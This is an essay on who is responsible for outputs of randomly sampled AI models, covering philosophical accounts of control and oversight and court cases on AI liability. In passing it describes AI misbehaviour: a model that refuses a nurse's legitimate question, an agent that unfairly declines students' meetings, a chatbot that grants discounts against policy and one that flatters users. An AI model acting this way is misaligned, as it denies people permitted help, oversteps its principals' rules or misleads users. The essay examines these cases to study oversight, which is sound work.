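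In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that people can be answerable even for harm that was neither their fault nor foreseeable. He uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. In Kiener's view, the driver has to answer to the parents because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. His answer may only need to be that he took care and failed, and that he is sorry.

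If Kiener is right, premise 1 is false for this kind of responsibility. It may still be true for blame, because it seems unfair to blame someone who kept the risk as low as anyone could expect.

AI systems also involve many more people than a lorry does. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that runs on software written by Carol. The software speeds up on clear roads, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the software speeds up, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. According to Kiener, Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. A developer, a deployer and a user could likewise each be answerable for the whole of a harmful output.

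In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) likewise rejects Sparrow's conclusion and distributes responsibility for these weapons along the military chain of command. Kiener thinks that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. That abundance may not help victims, who could be owed a brief explanation by each of a hundred people and still not find out whose decision mattered most.

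Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others, the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and a misalignment of control. A plausible example of misalignment is a deployer that promises its customers consistent answers but cannot change how the hosted model samples. We may know exactly which deployer made the promise, even though someone else controls the sampling needed to keep it.

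### Two identical models and one harmful output

Suppose two companies release identical models with identical safeguards. Each model receives 1,000 requests, and each answer has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful. Each company then has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of producing no harmful answers, so there is a 47% chance that exactly one company produces any.

If that happens, both companies made the same decisions, knew the same things and took the same risk. Only the random numbers differed. Many people would still blame the company that caused harm more than the other. Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck. Some accept that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control, which means rejecting premise 1.

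The difference is better explained by what each company owes. Both deserve the same blame, if any, for the risk they took, but only one has a victim to whom it owes an explanation, an apology and perhaps help. This fits Kiener's account and doesn't imply that a random number made one company worse than the other. The lucky company also has a reason to act as soon as it hears of the harm, because its model poses the same risk.

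Luck matters less as the number of requests grows. If each company received a million of these requests a day, both would almost certainly give some harmful answers. Chance would still determine which users got them, but a developer with that many users could not blame bad luck for giving harmful answers at all.

### What a developer foresaw and intended

A person can control an outcome without foreseeing it. For example, someone might flip a light switch without knowing that it is wired to a bomb. They control the explosion by Himmelreich's definition, since it happens if they flip the switch and doesn't happen if they don't. But nobody would blame them, because they could not have known about the bomb.

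A developer cannot foresee which particular output will be sampled but can often foresee what kind it will be. Himmelreich thinks any commander can foresee that an autonomous weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target. Armies test new weapons before using them, so he expects commanders to know roughly how often this happens.

Matthias's cancer program is another example of foresight, although he uses it to argue for the opposite conclusion. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would raise more false alarms. Matthias thinks they did the best they could, so nobody can justly hold them responsible for a false alarm if they made the program's limits clear. Perhaps they don't deserve blame, but they foresaw the false alarms and chose to accept them, so a patient who receives a false diagnosis can reasonably ask them to justify that choice.

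The developers of widely used chatbots can also foresee some situations in which an answer could do serious harm. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT indicate psychosis or mania, which he calculates to be about two million messages a week. OpenAI cannot predict how ChatGPT will answer each of these messages, but it knows that users will send them.

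Developers can't foresee everything, especially when people use a model for almost anything. They can easily foresee that such a model will make mistakes, but this is too vague to make every particular kind of harm foreseeable. A developer that tested the model properly can fairly say it didn't expect a new kind of failure, but only until users report that failure.

Hilbert himself puts intention first. He argues that every output can be traced to human intentions, even if nobody intended that output, because people make deliberate choices at every layer of making and using an AI system. He describes five layers, beginning with the choice of a training objective. The developer then selects the data and refines the model, the deployer writes instructions and chooses an audience, and the user writes a prompt. The last layer is the continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it. Hilbert would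 hold people more responsible the more specific their intentions were and the more foreseeable the result.

This works well when one choice pushes many outputs in the same direction. Hilbert mentions an algorithm that selected patients in the United States for extra care. Its designers meant no harm, but they used past healthcare costs to estimate how much care people needed, which biased the algorithm against Black patients.

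It works less well for a single unlucky draw. Developers deliberately train models to predict the next token, but that decision is a cause of every output, good or bad, just as pressing the start button is. Hilbert's layers are therefore a good list of people to question, but they don't show that any of these people controlled the output.

### Why randomness does not make the model responsible

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) rejects the idea that the model settled the output if no person did. He argues that a being can be morally responsible only if it can commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, which requires that its thoughts mean something to it. People can read 22°C on a thermometer, but the number means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's text.

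Keshet does not think that sampling changes this either, since "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". People don't become responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure just because nobody could predict it. Some models generate several answers and return the most common one, but he still considers this a statistical selection, because the model does not recognise any answer as supported by better reasons.

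One can accept his claim about randomness without accepting the rest of his argument. If a model with greedy decoding is not responsible for its outputs, its developer cannot make it responsible by raising the temperature, because that adds only a random number generator.

Keshet's claims about what models lack are more open to dispute. He writes, for instance, that developers do not use sampling during training, and that the training objective reflects only statistical patterns in language. This describes the first phase of training but not reinforcement learning, which uses responses sampled from the model itself. Models therefore learn from more than predicting existing text, though this doesn't prove that they understand anything.

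In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) is more open to the idea of AI agents. He proposes that a system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that has goals and beliefs, can choose between alternatives, and acts because of those goals and beliefs. A chess computer does not qualify, because a simple mechanical explanation works just as well. For a much more complex system, a mechanical explanation may be practically impossible. List does not claim that any current system has free will, but he cites Martela (2025), who argues that some agents built on language models do.

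List and Keshet agree about randomness, though they disagree about much else. List says that free will requires neither random algorithms nor unpredictable behaviour. For example, his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, and the choice is still his. He distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires the ability to think morally. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack that ability.

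So even if List is right about free will, a model would not become responsible by sampling its outputs. And if a future model were responsible for some other reason, this would not excuse its developer. Carol doesn't become less answerable for the crash because Dan is answerable too, and the same would be true if Dan were a machine.

### Which premises survive

The argument works only if "control" has the same meaning in premises 1 and 2. If controlling an outcome means settling whether it occurs, people can be responsible for outcomes they do not control, as the person with the revolver is, so premise 1 is false. If control also includes setting the odds or deciding to take the risk, premise 1 is more plausible, but premise 2 is false because the developer has some control. Either way, it does not follow that the developer is not responsible.

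Premise 3 holds in its narrower form. A developer can truthfully say that it didn't choose the harmful output over the others the model might have produced. But the developer still has to explain why the harmful output was as likely as it was, and why it released the model anyway.

Sometimes the developer will have a good explanation for the harm. It may have reduced the risk as far as anyone could expect, or perhaps nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. Then there may be nobody to blame. Matthias describes a familiar version of this, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society pays for the loss.

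## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

A developer that cannot choose a model's outputs may still control the process that produces them. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of this kind of control, which they called guidance control, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They sought to explain how a person can be responsible for an action even if nothing else could have happened.

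One of their examples is a learner in a car with two sets of controls. The learner turns right, and the instructor, who wants to go right anyway, does nothing. If the learner had tried to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and turned right. The learner could not have made the car go any other way, but she still guided it to the right.

### What guidance control requires

On this theory, a person guides an action if the process that leads to it recognises reasons, reacts to them and is the person's own. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that the process must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, but only has to make the person act on them in some. The requirement for reacting is weaker because people often see what they should do and then don't do it.

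A drug addict with irresistible cravings does not meet even the lower standard, because there are few or no circumstances in which she would act on her good reasons to stop.

People make a process their own by seeing themselves as the source of what they do and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. If a scientist secretly puts a chip in someone's brain, the decisions it causes may be very sensible, but they don't come from a process the person has made their own.

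A language model can recognise and react to reasons, at least in the sense that its outputs change when the reasons do. It is much less clear that a model could make this process its own, and the model could not do so if Keshet is right that its text means nothing to it.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapted guidance control to people who act through machines. At the time, campaigners and diplomats were demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may have too little information and too few options to influence what happens.

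They propose two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands it and their own responsibility for it.

Tracking corresponds to recognising and reacting to reasons. Tracing roughly replaces ownership, because the machine cannot take responsibility for the process and so a person has to.

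*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares a system that tracks reasons to a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but stays still when only the humidity changes, so it tracks temperature and not humidity. Similarly, a system tracks a reason if its behavior would change with that reason.

### Tracking in a sampled system

With a sampled model, we usually can't say what a particular output would have been if the reasons had been different. On Beckers's account, we can only give probabilities. Tracking therefore requires that when the relevant reasons change, the probability of each kind of output changes in the right direction and by enough.

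Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much of a certain sedative will make an adult unconscious. One is a nurse using her hospital's own service. The other is a man who has just written that he wants to drug his flatmate. There is a good reason to answer the nurse and a good reason to refuse the man. Three models might respond like this:

| Model | How often it refuses the nurse | How often it refuses the man |
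|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 99.9% |
| B | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| C | 60% | 70% |

Model C's probabilities move in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Model B refuses the man exactly as often as Model A does, but it refuses the nurse just as often, so it isn't responding to the reason for refusing him. Someone who tests only dangerous requests cannot tell A and B apart. A proper test changes the reason and keeps everything else as similar as possible. It also changes things that shouldn't matter, such as the spelling, to check that the probabilities stay about the same.

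It is harder to say how large a change is enough. If Model A refused the man 99% of the time instead of 99.9%, the difference between its two refusal rates would shrink only from 97.9 to 97 percentage points, but he would get his answer ten times as often. How much this matters depends on what he could do with the answer.

### A model that refuses 999 times in 1,000

On average, Model A refuses the man's request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once. Does it track the reason to refuse?

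The model easily meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard for responsiveness to reasons. It only has to react to the reason in some circumstances, and it does so in almost every draw. Similarly, a pharmacist who has turned away forged prescriptions for twenty years, but accepts one when she is tired one afternoon, still has guidance control, which is why her employer can blame her for the lapse. The same process produced all the model's answers, so it seems odd to say that the process responded to reasons in 999 cases but not in the last one.

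The opposing argument is that the man's intention was the same in all 1,000 draws, so the reason to refuse was just as strong in the one that went wrong. Only the random numbers differed, and a random number is not a reason to refuse or comply. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define tracking with conditionals like those of the philosopher Robert Nozick. In this case, the conditionals would be that the model would refuse if there were a reason to refuse, and would not refuse if there were none. Model A violates the first conditional once in 1,000 draws.

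Taken strictly, however, this would rule out tracking in almost any sampled system, because unwanted outputs nearly always have a nonzero probability. It would probably rule out tracking in people too.

A better objection is that Fischer and Ravizza designed their test for another purpose. They wanted to know whom we can hold responsible, so they had to set a low bar for reacting. A thief who would have stopped only if he had seen a police officer is responsive enough to deserve blame, but that responsiveness would not make a shopkeeper feel safe. People who want meaningful control over a machine are in the shopkeeper's position. They need the machine to act on the reason, and knowing that it usually can does little to reassure them.

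This objection is convincing, and it means a model can pass Fischer and Ravizza's test and still be badly controlled. But no single rate is high enough for every purpose. Model A's output distribution tracks the reason, and whether it does so well enough depends on the harm and on how often people ask. Someone who can keep asking has a $1 - 0.999^n$ chance of getting at least one answer in $n$ attempts, which reaches 50% after 693 attempts.

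A person who asks 693 times gives the service another reason to refuse. The model may not respond to this reason, because it usually starts each conversation afresh, but the deployer can respond by blocking anyone who keeps repeating a dangerous request. We should therefore apply the tracking condition to the whole service, including its filters and staff, not just to the model.

The same failure rate can also result from a different fault. Suppose a model always refuses 999 wordings of the request and always complies with one other. If people use all the wordings equally often, it fails as often as Model A, but for that one wording it doesn't track the reason at all. Anyone who discovers the wording can get the answer every time. But the developer may find it easier to fix one bad wording than a small risk spread across all of them.

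### Who understands the system well enough?

Tracing requires a particular person, not just a company. According to Veluwenkamp, this person must take part in designing or using the system, have the mental and physical abilities the role requires, and be aware of that role and the responsibility it brings.

In a large laboratory, it may be hard to find one person who understands the whole system, even if the staff together do. The researchers who trained the model know the data and the methods but may not have followed the safety tests. The testers know how often the model failed, but perhaps not why. The manager who approves the release may have read only a summary.

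The manager is probably the best candidate, because she decides whether anyone outside the company will use the model. She needs to know what the model can do, how it fails, whom it might hurt, and that the decision is hers, but she doesn't need to be able to build a model herself.

Suppose a developer knows that her model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, but nobody can tell her why. In one way, knowing the rate seems good enough. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands. A doctor who knows that a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000 can weigh that risk, warn the patient and watch for symptoms.

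However, a failure rate is reliable only under conditions like those of the test. Unless someone knows why the model complied, nobody can be sure the rate will stay the same in Turkish, in a long conversation or after a deployer has changed the system instructions. The doctor has a similar problem if the trials included only adults and her patient is a child.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that people would lack a proper understanding of a thermometer if it moved the mercury at random. Whether randomness is a similar problem for sampled models depends on what people know about it. Someone who knows that a thermometer is wrong by up to one degree in either direction can still use it to decide whether to wear a coat, though not to check a child for a mild fever. Likewise, a developer who knows a model's failure rate knows enough to release it if people will use it much as the testers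 did and the risk is tolerable. For other uses, the developer needs to know more about the cause of the failures, or at least to test again.

### Four properties of a controllable system

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

1. It has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays inside it.
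2. The people and the AI have appropriate representations of the situation that are compatible with each other.
3. Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The idea of a domain comes from carmakers, who define the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the idea from what a system can do to what it ought to do. For example, a person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought to use it on nails.

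They also describe an employer that uses AI to score job candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in video interviews. The employer decides what score is good enough for the next round, but nobody explains to the employer or the candidates how the AI arrived at a score. The employer therefore has the authority to reject candidates but little ability to tell whether the scores are fair.

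Some hosting companies no longer let deployers change a language model's temperature. The third property implies that these deployers should not have to take responsibility for how the model samples. The first property is harder to achieve, because people ask a general chatbot about almost anything, and no developer can list every situation in advance. For the fourth property, the links have to lead to the people who chose the training, the instructions and the release, because nobody chose the particular output.

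### Which reasons count?

Veluwenkamp criticises the framework for leaving it unclear what kind of reason a system should track. A motivating reason is what makes someone act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, but the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

Researchers who apply the framework often define reasons as intentions or plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. The addict also acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will give her a high. She lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons to stop. A system that tracks only what people want has the same defect. A chatbot that helps the man drug his flatmate is tracking his motivating reasons, and one that flatters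 users because the company wants them to keep chatting is tracking the company's.

But normative reasons create another problem, because they may not belong to anyone in particular. For a classical utilitarian, if an action would produce the most happiness, that is a reason for everyone to support it. The developer, the deployer and the user then all have the same reasons, so we can't tell who controlled the system by asking whose reasons it tracked.

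Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses to this problem. Supporters of the framework can deny that normative reasons are shared in this way, which would conflict with many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for doing so. Or they can stop using tracking to decide who is responsible and use only tracing for that, which he finds most plausible. The third option simplifies the theory, since tracking is then used only to judge how well the system behaves. But responsibility then depends entirely on the tracing condition, which large laboratories will find hard to satisfy.

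Sometimes the reasons don't favour any single output. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. Suppose a patient has to choose between a treatment that offers more years of life and one that causes less pain. If a model recommends each half the time, either recommendation may be reasonable, but the patient gets one by chance. It would be better for the model to explain both treatments and let the patient choose.

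### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, restate their argument, first published in 2023, that there are no responsibility gaps, only control gaps. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting but blaming any human is impossible. They consider this incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible.

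In their view, people who believe in these gaps forget that some harms are blameless accidents, and that someone may deserve blame indirectly for an earlier decision. They also reject Himmelreich's comparison of the machine with a person who did the same thing, because a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child. When a toddler breaks a vase, nobody thinks that blame is missing.

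The charge of incoherence depends on how they use the word "fitting". They stipulate that fitting blame always gives someone a reason to blame, but a critic could reply that blame can be fitting even when nobody has a reason to blame, just as a joke can be funny even if nobody is left to laugh at it. Their argument is also only about blame, so it does not show that victims will always find someone who owes them an explanation, as Kiener's lorry driver owes the parents.

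They think the real danger is a control gap, which an agent has when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. By moral control they mean roughly what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. How much moral control an agent should have depends on risk, so there is a control gap exactly when the agent exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has one as soon as he sets off, even if he gets home safely. A careful, sober driver may hit someone because the sun was in her eyes without having a control gap.

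This idea suits sampled models because a control gap can exist before anything goes wrong. If two companies release identical models in the same circumstances, both have a control gap or neither does, even if only one model has produced a harmful answer so far. Model A's rate of one in 1,000 might be acceptable for rude jokes but not for help with drugging people.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the people who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to close these gaps, and they describe four ways of doing so:

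- Make the machine a genuine moral agent.
- Give people meaningful control over it.
- Add safety barriers.
- Restrict the circumstances in which it operates, as when regulators keep drones away from towns.

A developer can let staff intervene, add filters and offer a risky model only to verified organisations, even though nobody knows how to make a chatbot a moral agent.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke objected that the theory would allow any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that we may hold machines to a higher standard, since we forgive some flaws in people because those flaws are part of being human.

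A more serious problem is that control plays a very small part in the theory. If a control gap is just an unacceptable risk, a developer can close it by keeping the model away from anything it could damage, without gaining any influence over its outputs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this, and say that barriers and restrictions reduce the amount of control a machine needs. The idea of a control gap therefore helps in deciding whether a developer may release a model, but it is of little use in judging how much control the developer has. Someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

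Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also claim that a control gap in a machine is always due to a failure by the people behind it. This seems too strong, since a laboratory might test a model as carefully as anyone could expect and still miss a new kind of failure. However, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that these people are only "in principle" to blame, which allows for an excuse.

### Control before the outputs exist

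A developer makes most of its decisions before anyone sends the model a prompt. Two papers from 2026 offer different accounts of how people can be in control at that stage.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal doesn't count if it would come about anyway, like the sunrise, or if someone achieves it by chance alone. But a goal can include a number, as when engineers want a machine to work 95% of the time.

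A developer can aim for at most one dangerous answer in 1,000 requests. If it reliably achieves this, it controls the rate of dangerous answers but not the next answer. Chin and colleagues allow for this because they think control always depends on who has it and at what level. But if a model is too weak to give dangerous answers, its developer meets the target without controlling anything.

They list four aspects of control. The developer must be able to set goals and change them later. It needs a working loop in which it observes what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It also needs what they call requisite variety, meaning enough ways to deal with whatever obstacles arise. Finally, the goals of each part of the system must fit the goals of the whole. Their example of a bad fit is an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against the airline's policy.

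These requirements continue after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights usually can't see what people do with their copies and can't correct those copies, so it has no feedback loop. A developer that hosts the model keeps the loop but may lack enough variety in its corrections. Users constantly invent new wordings, and a developer whose only remedy is months of retraining will fall behind.

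The definition is morally neutral. A criminal who trains a model to help poisoners, and reliably gets what he wants, has as much control as a careful developer. People use the word "control" this way, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a kind of control that also responds to moral reasons.

Baum and colleagues write about agents, which take so many small steps that nobody can check each one without losing the benefit of using them. They propose "anticipatory" oversight, in which the person the agent works for writes a normative agenda before it starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, the person reads the records of what the agent did and revises the agenda. Wood (2025) similarly argues that, for weapons, limits set in advance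 can preserve control and responsibility even if nobody supervises the weapon while it operates.

Baum and colleagues describe a research leader whose agent manages her correspondence. The agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but over a week it disproportionately turns down students she has a duty to supervise.

Sampling makes such a pattern harder to notice in any single case, but counting still reveals it. Suppose the agent declines 30% of students' requests and 10% of journalists'. A fair agent might have made any one of those refusals, but a few hundred of them would show the difference. The research leader can then change the agenda and check whether the percentages change too, which tests statistical tracking.

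Baum and colleagues use the supervisor's role to answer Veluwenkamp's worry about shared reasons. Everyone may have some reason to want students to get good supervision, but she has a special duty to these students because she is their supervisor, so if the agent tracks that duty, it tracks her reasons.

Like Kiener's lorry driver, she has to answer for harm that her role required her to guard against, even if her agenda was reasonable. If the agent couldn't follow a reasonable agenda because its developer built it badly, the developer has to answer for the harm too.

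They admit that people could write agendas just for show, and that writing them properly takes a lot of time. Their account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents. A developer with millions of users can't write an agenda for each of them, because it doesn't know their roles. But it can write default rules and build a system that lets users express their reasons, read what the agent did and make changes that take effect.

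The two accounts differ on Model B, which refuses the nurse as often as the man. If the developer's only goal is to give at most one dangerous answer in 1,000 requests, Model B meets it, and Chin and colleagues could say that the developer is in control. They could object only if the developer also wanted to help nurses. Baum and colleagues would ask whether the model's behaviour changes when its instructions give it a good reason to answer. If it still refuses, it isn't tracking the agenda, even if its refusal rate looks safe.

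The two accounts also differ on what a developer should do before release. On Chin and colleagues' account, the developer should choose goals it can measure and keep the means to correct the model later. Baum and colleagues would also want the developer to make sure that people can state their reasons, check the results against those reasons and revise them. They think the evidence suggests that current agents do not allow this. They also think developers and deployers should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

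## How the law decides whether a developer controlled an output

Courts rarely give a general definition of control. They decide who has to pay damages for an output or stop producing it, and what counts as control depends on the branch of law.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two companies in the OpenAI group because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich regional court LG München I ruled mostly in GEMA's favour in November 2025. According to the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as how the chorus of a song went.

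OpenAI argued that users were responsible because the model produces lyrics only when someone asks for them. The court rejected this argument, Euronews (2025) reported. According to an editor's headnote to the judgment, the operator is liable because it has *Tatherrschaft*, a German legal term for control over an act. A user can take over that control by provoking an output, but a simple prompt is not enough. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the deciding facts were that OpenAI had selected the training data, determined the architecture, and built and run the system. Calderonio traces responsibility to the last human decision, which here was the user's prompt, whereas the court looked at OpenAI's earlier decisions.

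The judgment describes temperature, top-k sampling and seeds at length. GEMA argued that the model always computes the same probabilities for the same input, and that OpenAI chose to add a random draw afterwards. But *Tatherrschaft* (control over the act), as the headnote describes it, doesn't depend on whether GEMA was right.

PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the court ruled out chance as an explanation for the match between the outputs and the songs because the lyrics were too long and complex. The arithmetic supports this. If a model had never seen a 50-token verse but had a 50% chance of getting each token right, it would produce the whole verse less than once in a quadrillion draws. The random draw may determine which altered version of a song a user gets, but only training can explain why the model produces the song at all. This reasoning wouldn't work for a short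 false statement, such as a wrong birthday, because a model could easily produce one by chance.

The ruling is not final. An appeal was pending in April 2026, according to the law professor Förster (2026).

In July 2026, the same court decided a similar case about Suno, a service that generates music. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop reproducing adapted versions of six musical works in its outputs. GEMA's side had entered the original lyrics, the title and a style for each song. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", they entered the identical prompt 176 times. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so they may have had about 350 to choose from, and GEMA picked the ones that showed the infringement most clearly. GEMA said that the other prompts had also led to infringing outputs, so we can't tell how rare the clearest ones were. But the order covers "Atemlos" too, so a claimant apparently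 doesn't have to get the output at the first attempt. (Suno could still appeal when the court gave this judgment.)

### Why a prompter is not an author

*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025) reports that the US Copyright Office has refused copyright to people for images they made with AI generators, and that it maintained in 2025 that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be an author. One unsuccessful applicant, Jason Allen, had gone through more than 600 rounds of prompts. In an earlier case, the Office accepted the text and arrangement of the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its images, which the author had made with Midjourney.

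Elmahjub agrees with the Office, largely because of randomness. Elmahjub argues that prompters who can neither foresee nor dictate what the picture will look like have influenced it but not created it.

However, randomness can't be the main problem. If the generator used a fixed seed and always returned the same picture for the same prompt, someone who typed "a lighthouse in a storm" could predict the picture after seeing it once, but still wouldn't have decided where the waves break or how the light falls. In the *Zarya* case, the Office reasoned that these visual features came from Midjourney's interpretation of the prompts, which would be just as true of a generator with no random element.

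The same reasoning would certainly prevent the developer from being the author, whether or not it would also deny the developer control. Midjourney's engineers decided even less about Allen's picture than he did, since they didn't know he wanted it. Elmahjub accepts the consequence that nobody owns such a picture and anyone may use it.

The developer may still be liable for the picture. If a dog runs through wet paint and then across a neighbour's carpet, its owner is not the author of the pattern but may well have to pay for the carpet. Copyright rewards creative choices, so the Office has good reason to ask who made them. In GEMA, the court only had to decide who was responsible for the copying, and people can copy a song without making any creative choices.

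The UK has a less demanding rule for authorship. Under a 1988 act, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Elmahjub notes that the UK Intellectual Property Office doubts whether this rule suits modern AI. If it does apply, a user or a developer could qualify as the author without having controlled any detail of the work.

### A false accusation in Georgia

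In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It falsely claimed that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. Walters, who had nothing to do with the suit, sued OpenAI for defamation in the state of Georgia, and in May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that she gave three reasons, each of which would have been enough:

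- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- He had not shown that he was entitled to damages.

None of these depends on whether OpenAI could have determined which sentence ChatGPT produced. The model's unreliability helped OpenAI. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist about inaccurate information. Someone who has just read several such warnings has less reason to believe the model's next sentence.

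If warnings were always enough, a developer could protect itself by releasing a worse model and warning people about its errors. But a developer that made no effort to reduce errors would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care, and so that it was not at fault. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, says it won on fault because of both OpenAI's warnings and its work to reduce false outputs. The argument about warnings may also weaken as models improve and readers have better reasons to trust them.

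As a public figure, Walters also had to meet a higher standard of fault. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he had to show that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that it was likely circulating false information. OpenAI didn't know about this sentence, but it knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things. A future court may have to decide whether knowing a model's error rate counts as being aware that a statement is likely false. The Georgia judge didn't have to decide this because Walters had not shown even ordinary carelessness.

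### Control as the power to update

Under European law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. This rule is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), also known as the EU Product Liability Directive or Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive counts software as a product, even if people use it only over the internet, and counts the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

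The rules don't apply to new products yet. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt them into national law. They will apply to products that first go on the market or into service after that date, while older products will stay under the 1985 directive. But a product counts as new if an update substantially modifies it, so a chatbot released in 2025 could still come under the new rules.

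The directive contains a definition of "manufacturer's control". A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer does either of these things:

- It modifies the product, adds or supplies a component (including a software update), or allows someone else to do so.
- It keeps the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, directly or through someone else.

Control matters because it extends the time during which a manufacturer is liable for defects. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't do so if the defect is due to software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A developer that hosts a model and changes it silently therefore can't excuse a new fault by showing that the original version was safe. Control in this sense doesn't depend on choosing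 or predicting what the software does on a particular occasion.

The directive also deals with the excuse that Matthias allowed the elevator manufacturer. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and the behaviour causes harm. (The executive in the elevator would still get nothing, because missing a profitable meeting is a purely financial loss. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.)

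A developer that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, usually can't update other people's copies. The directive doesn't apply to a model released as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. Someone who substantially modifies a copy outside the original developer's control, for example by training it further, and then offers it to others becomes its manufacturer.

### Can one rare answer show a defect?

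Suppose a health chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller in one answer out of 100,000, and a user takes that dose and damages her liver. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive doesn't set a failure rate above which software is defective. Courts have to consider how much safety the public at large can expect, and the public can expect more when a failure could be deadly.

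The developer might compare the answer to a rare side effect, since a useful drug can harm a few patients without being defective. The user's lawyer might instead compare it to a glass bottle that explodes in a customer's hand. The directive uses this bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, from which a court should presume a defect, so the customer doesn't have to prove how often other bottles explode.

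A dangerous dose is more like the bottle if any pharmacist would see the danger at once, and more like the side effect if doctors disagree about the dose or the chatbot couldn't be useful without taking some risk. Either way, the developer can't rely on a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes. Under the recitals, listing every conceivable side effect isn't enough to avoid liability, so warnings would help a developer less here than they helped OpenAI in Georgia.

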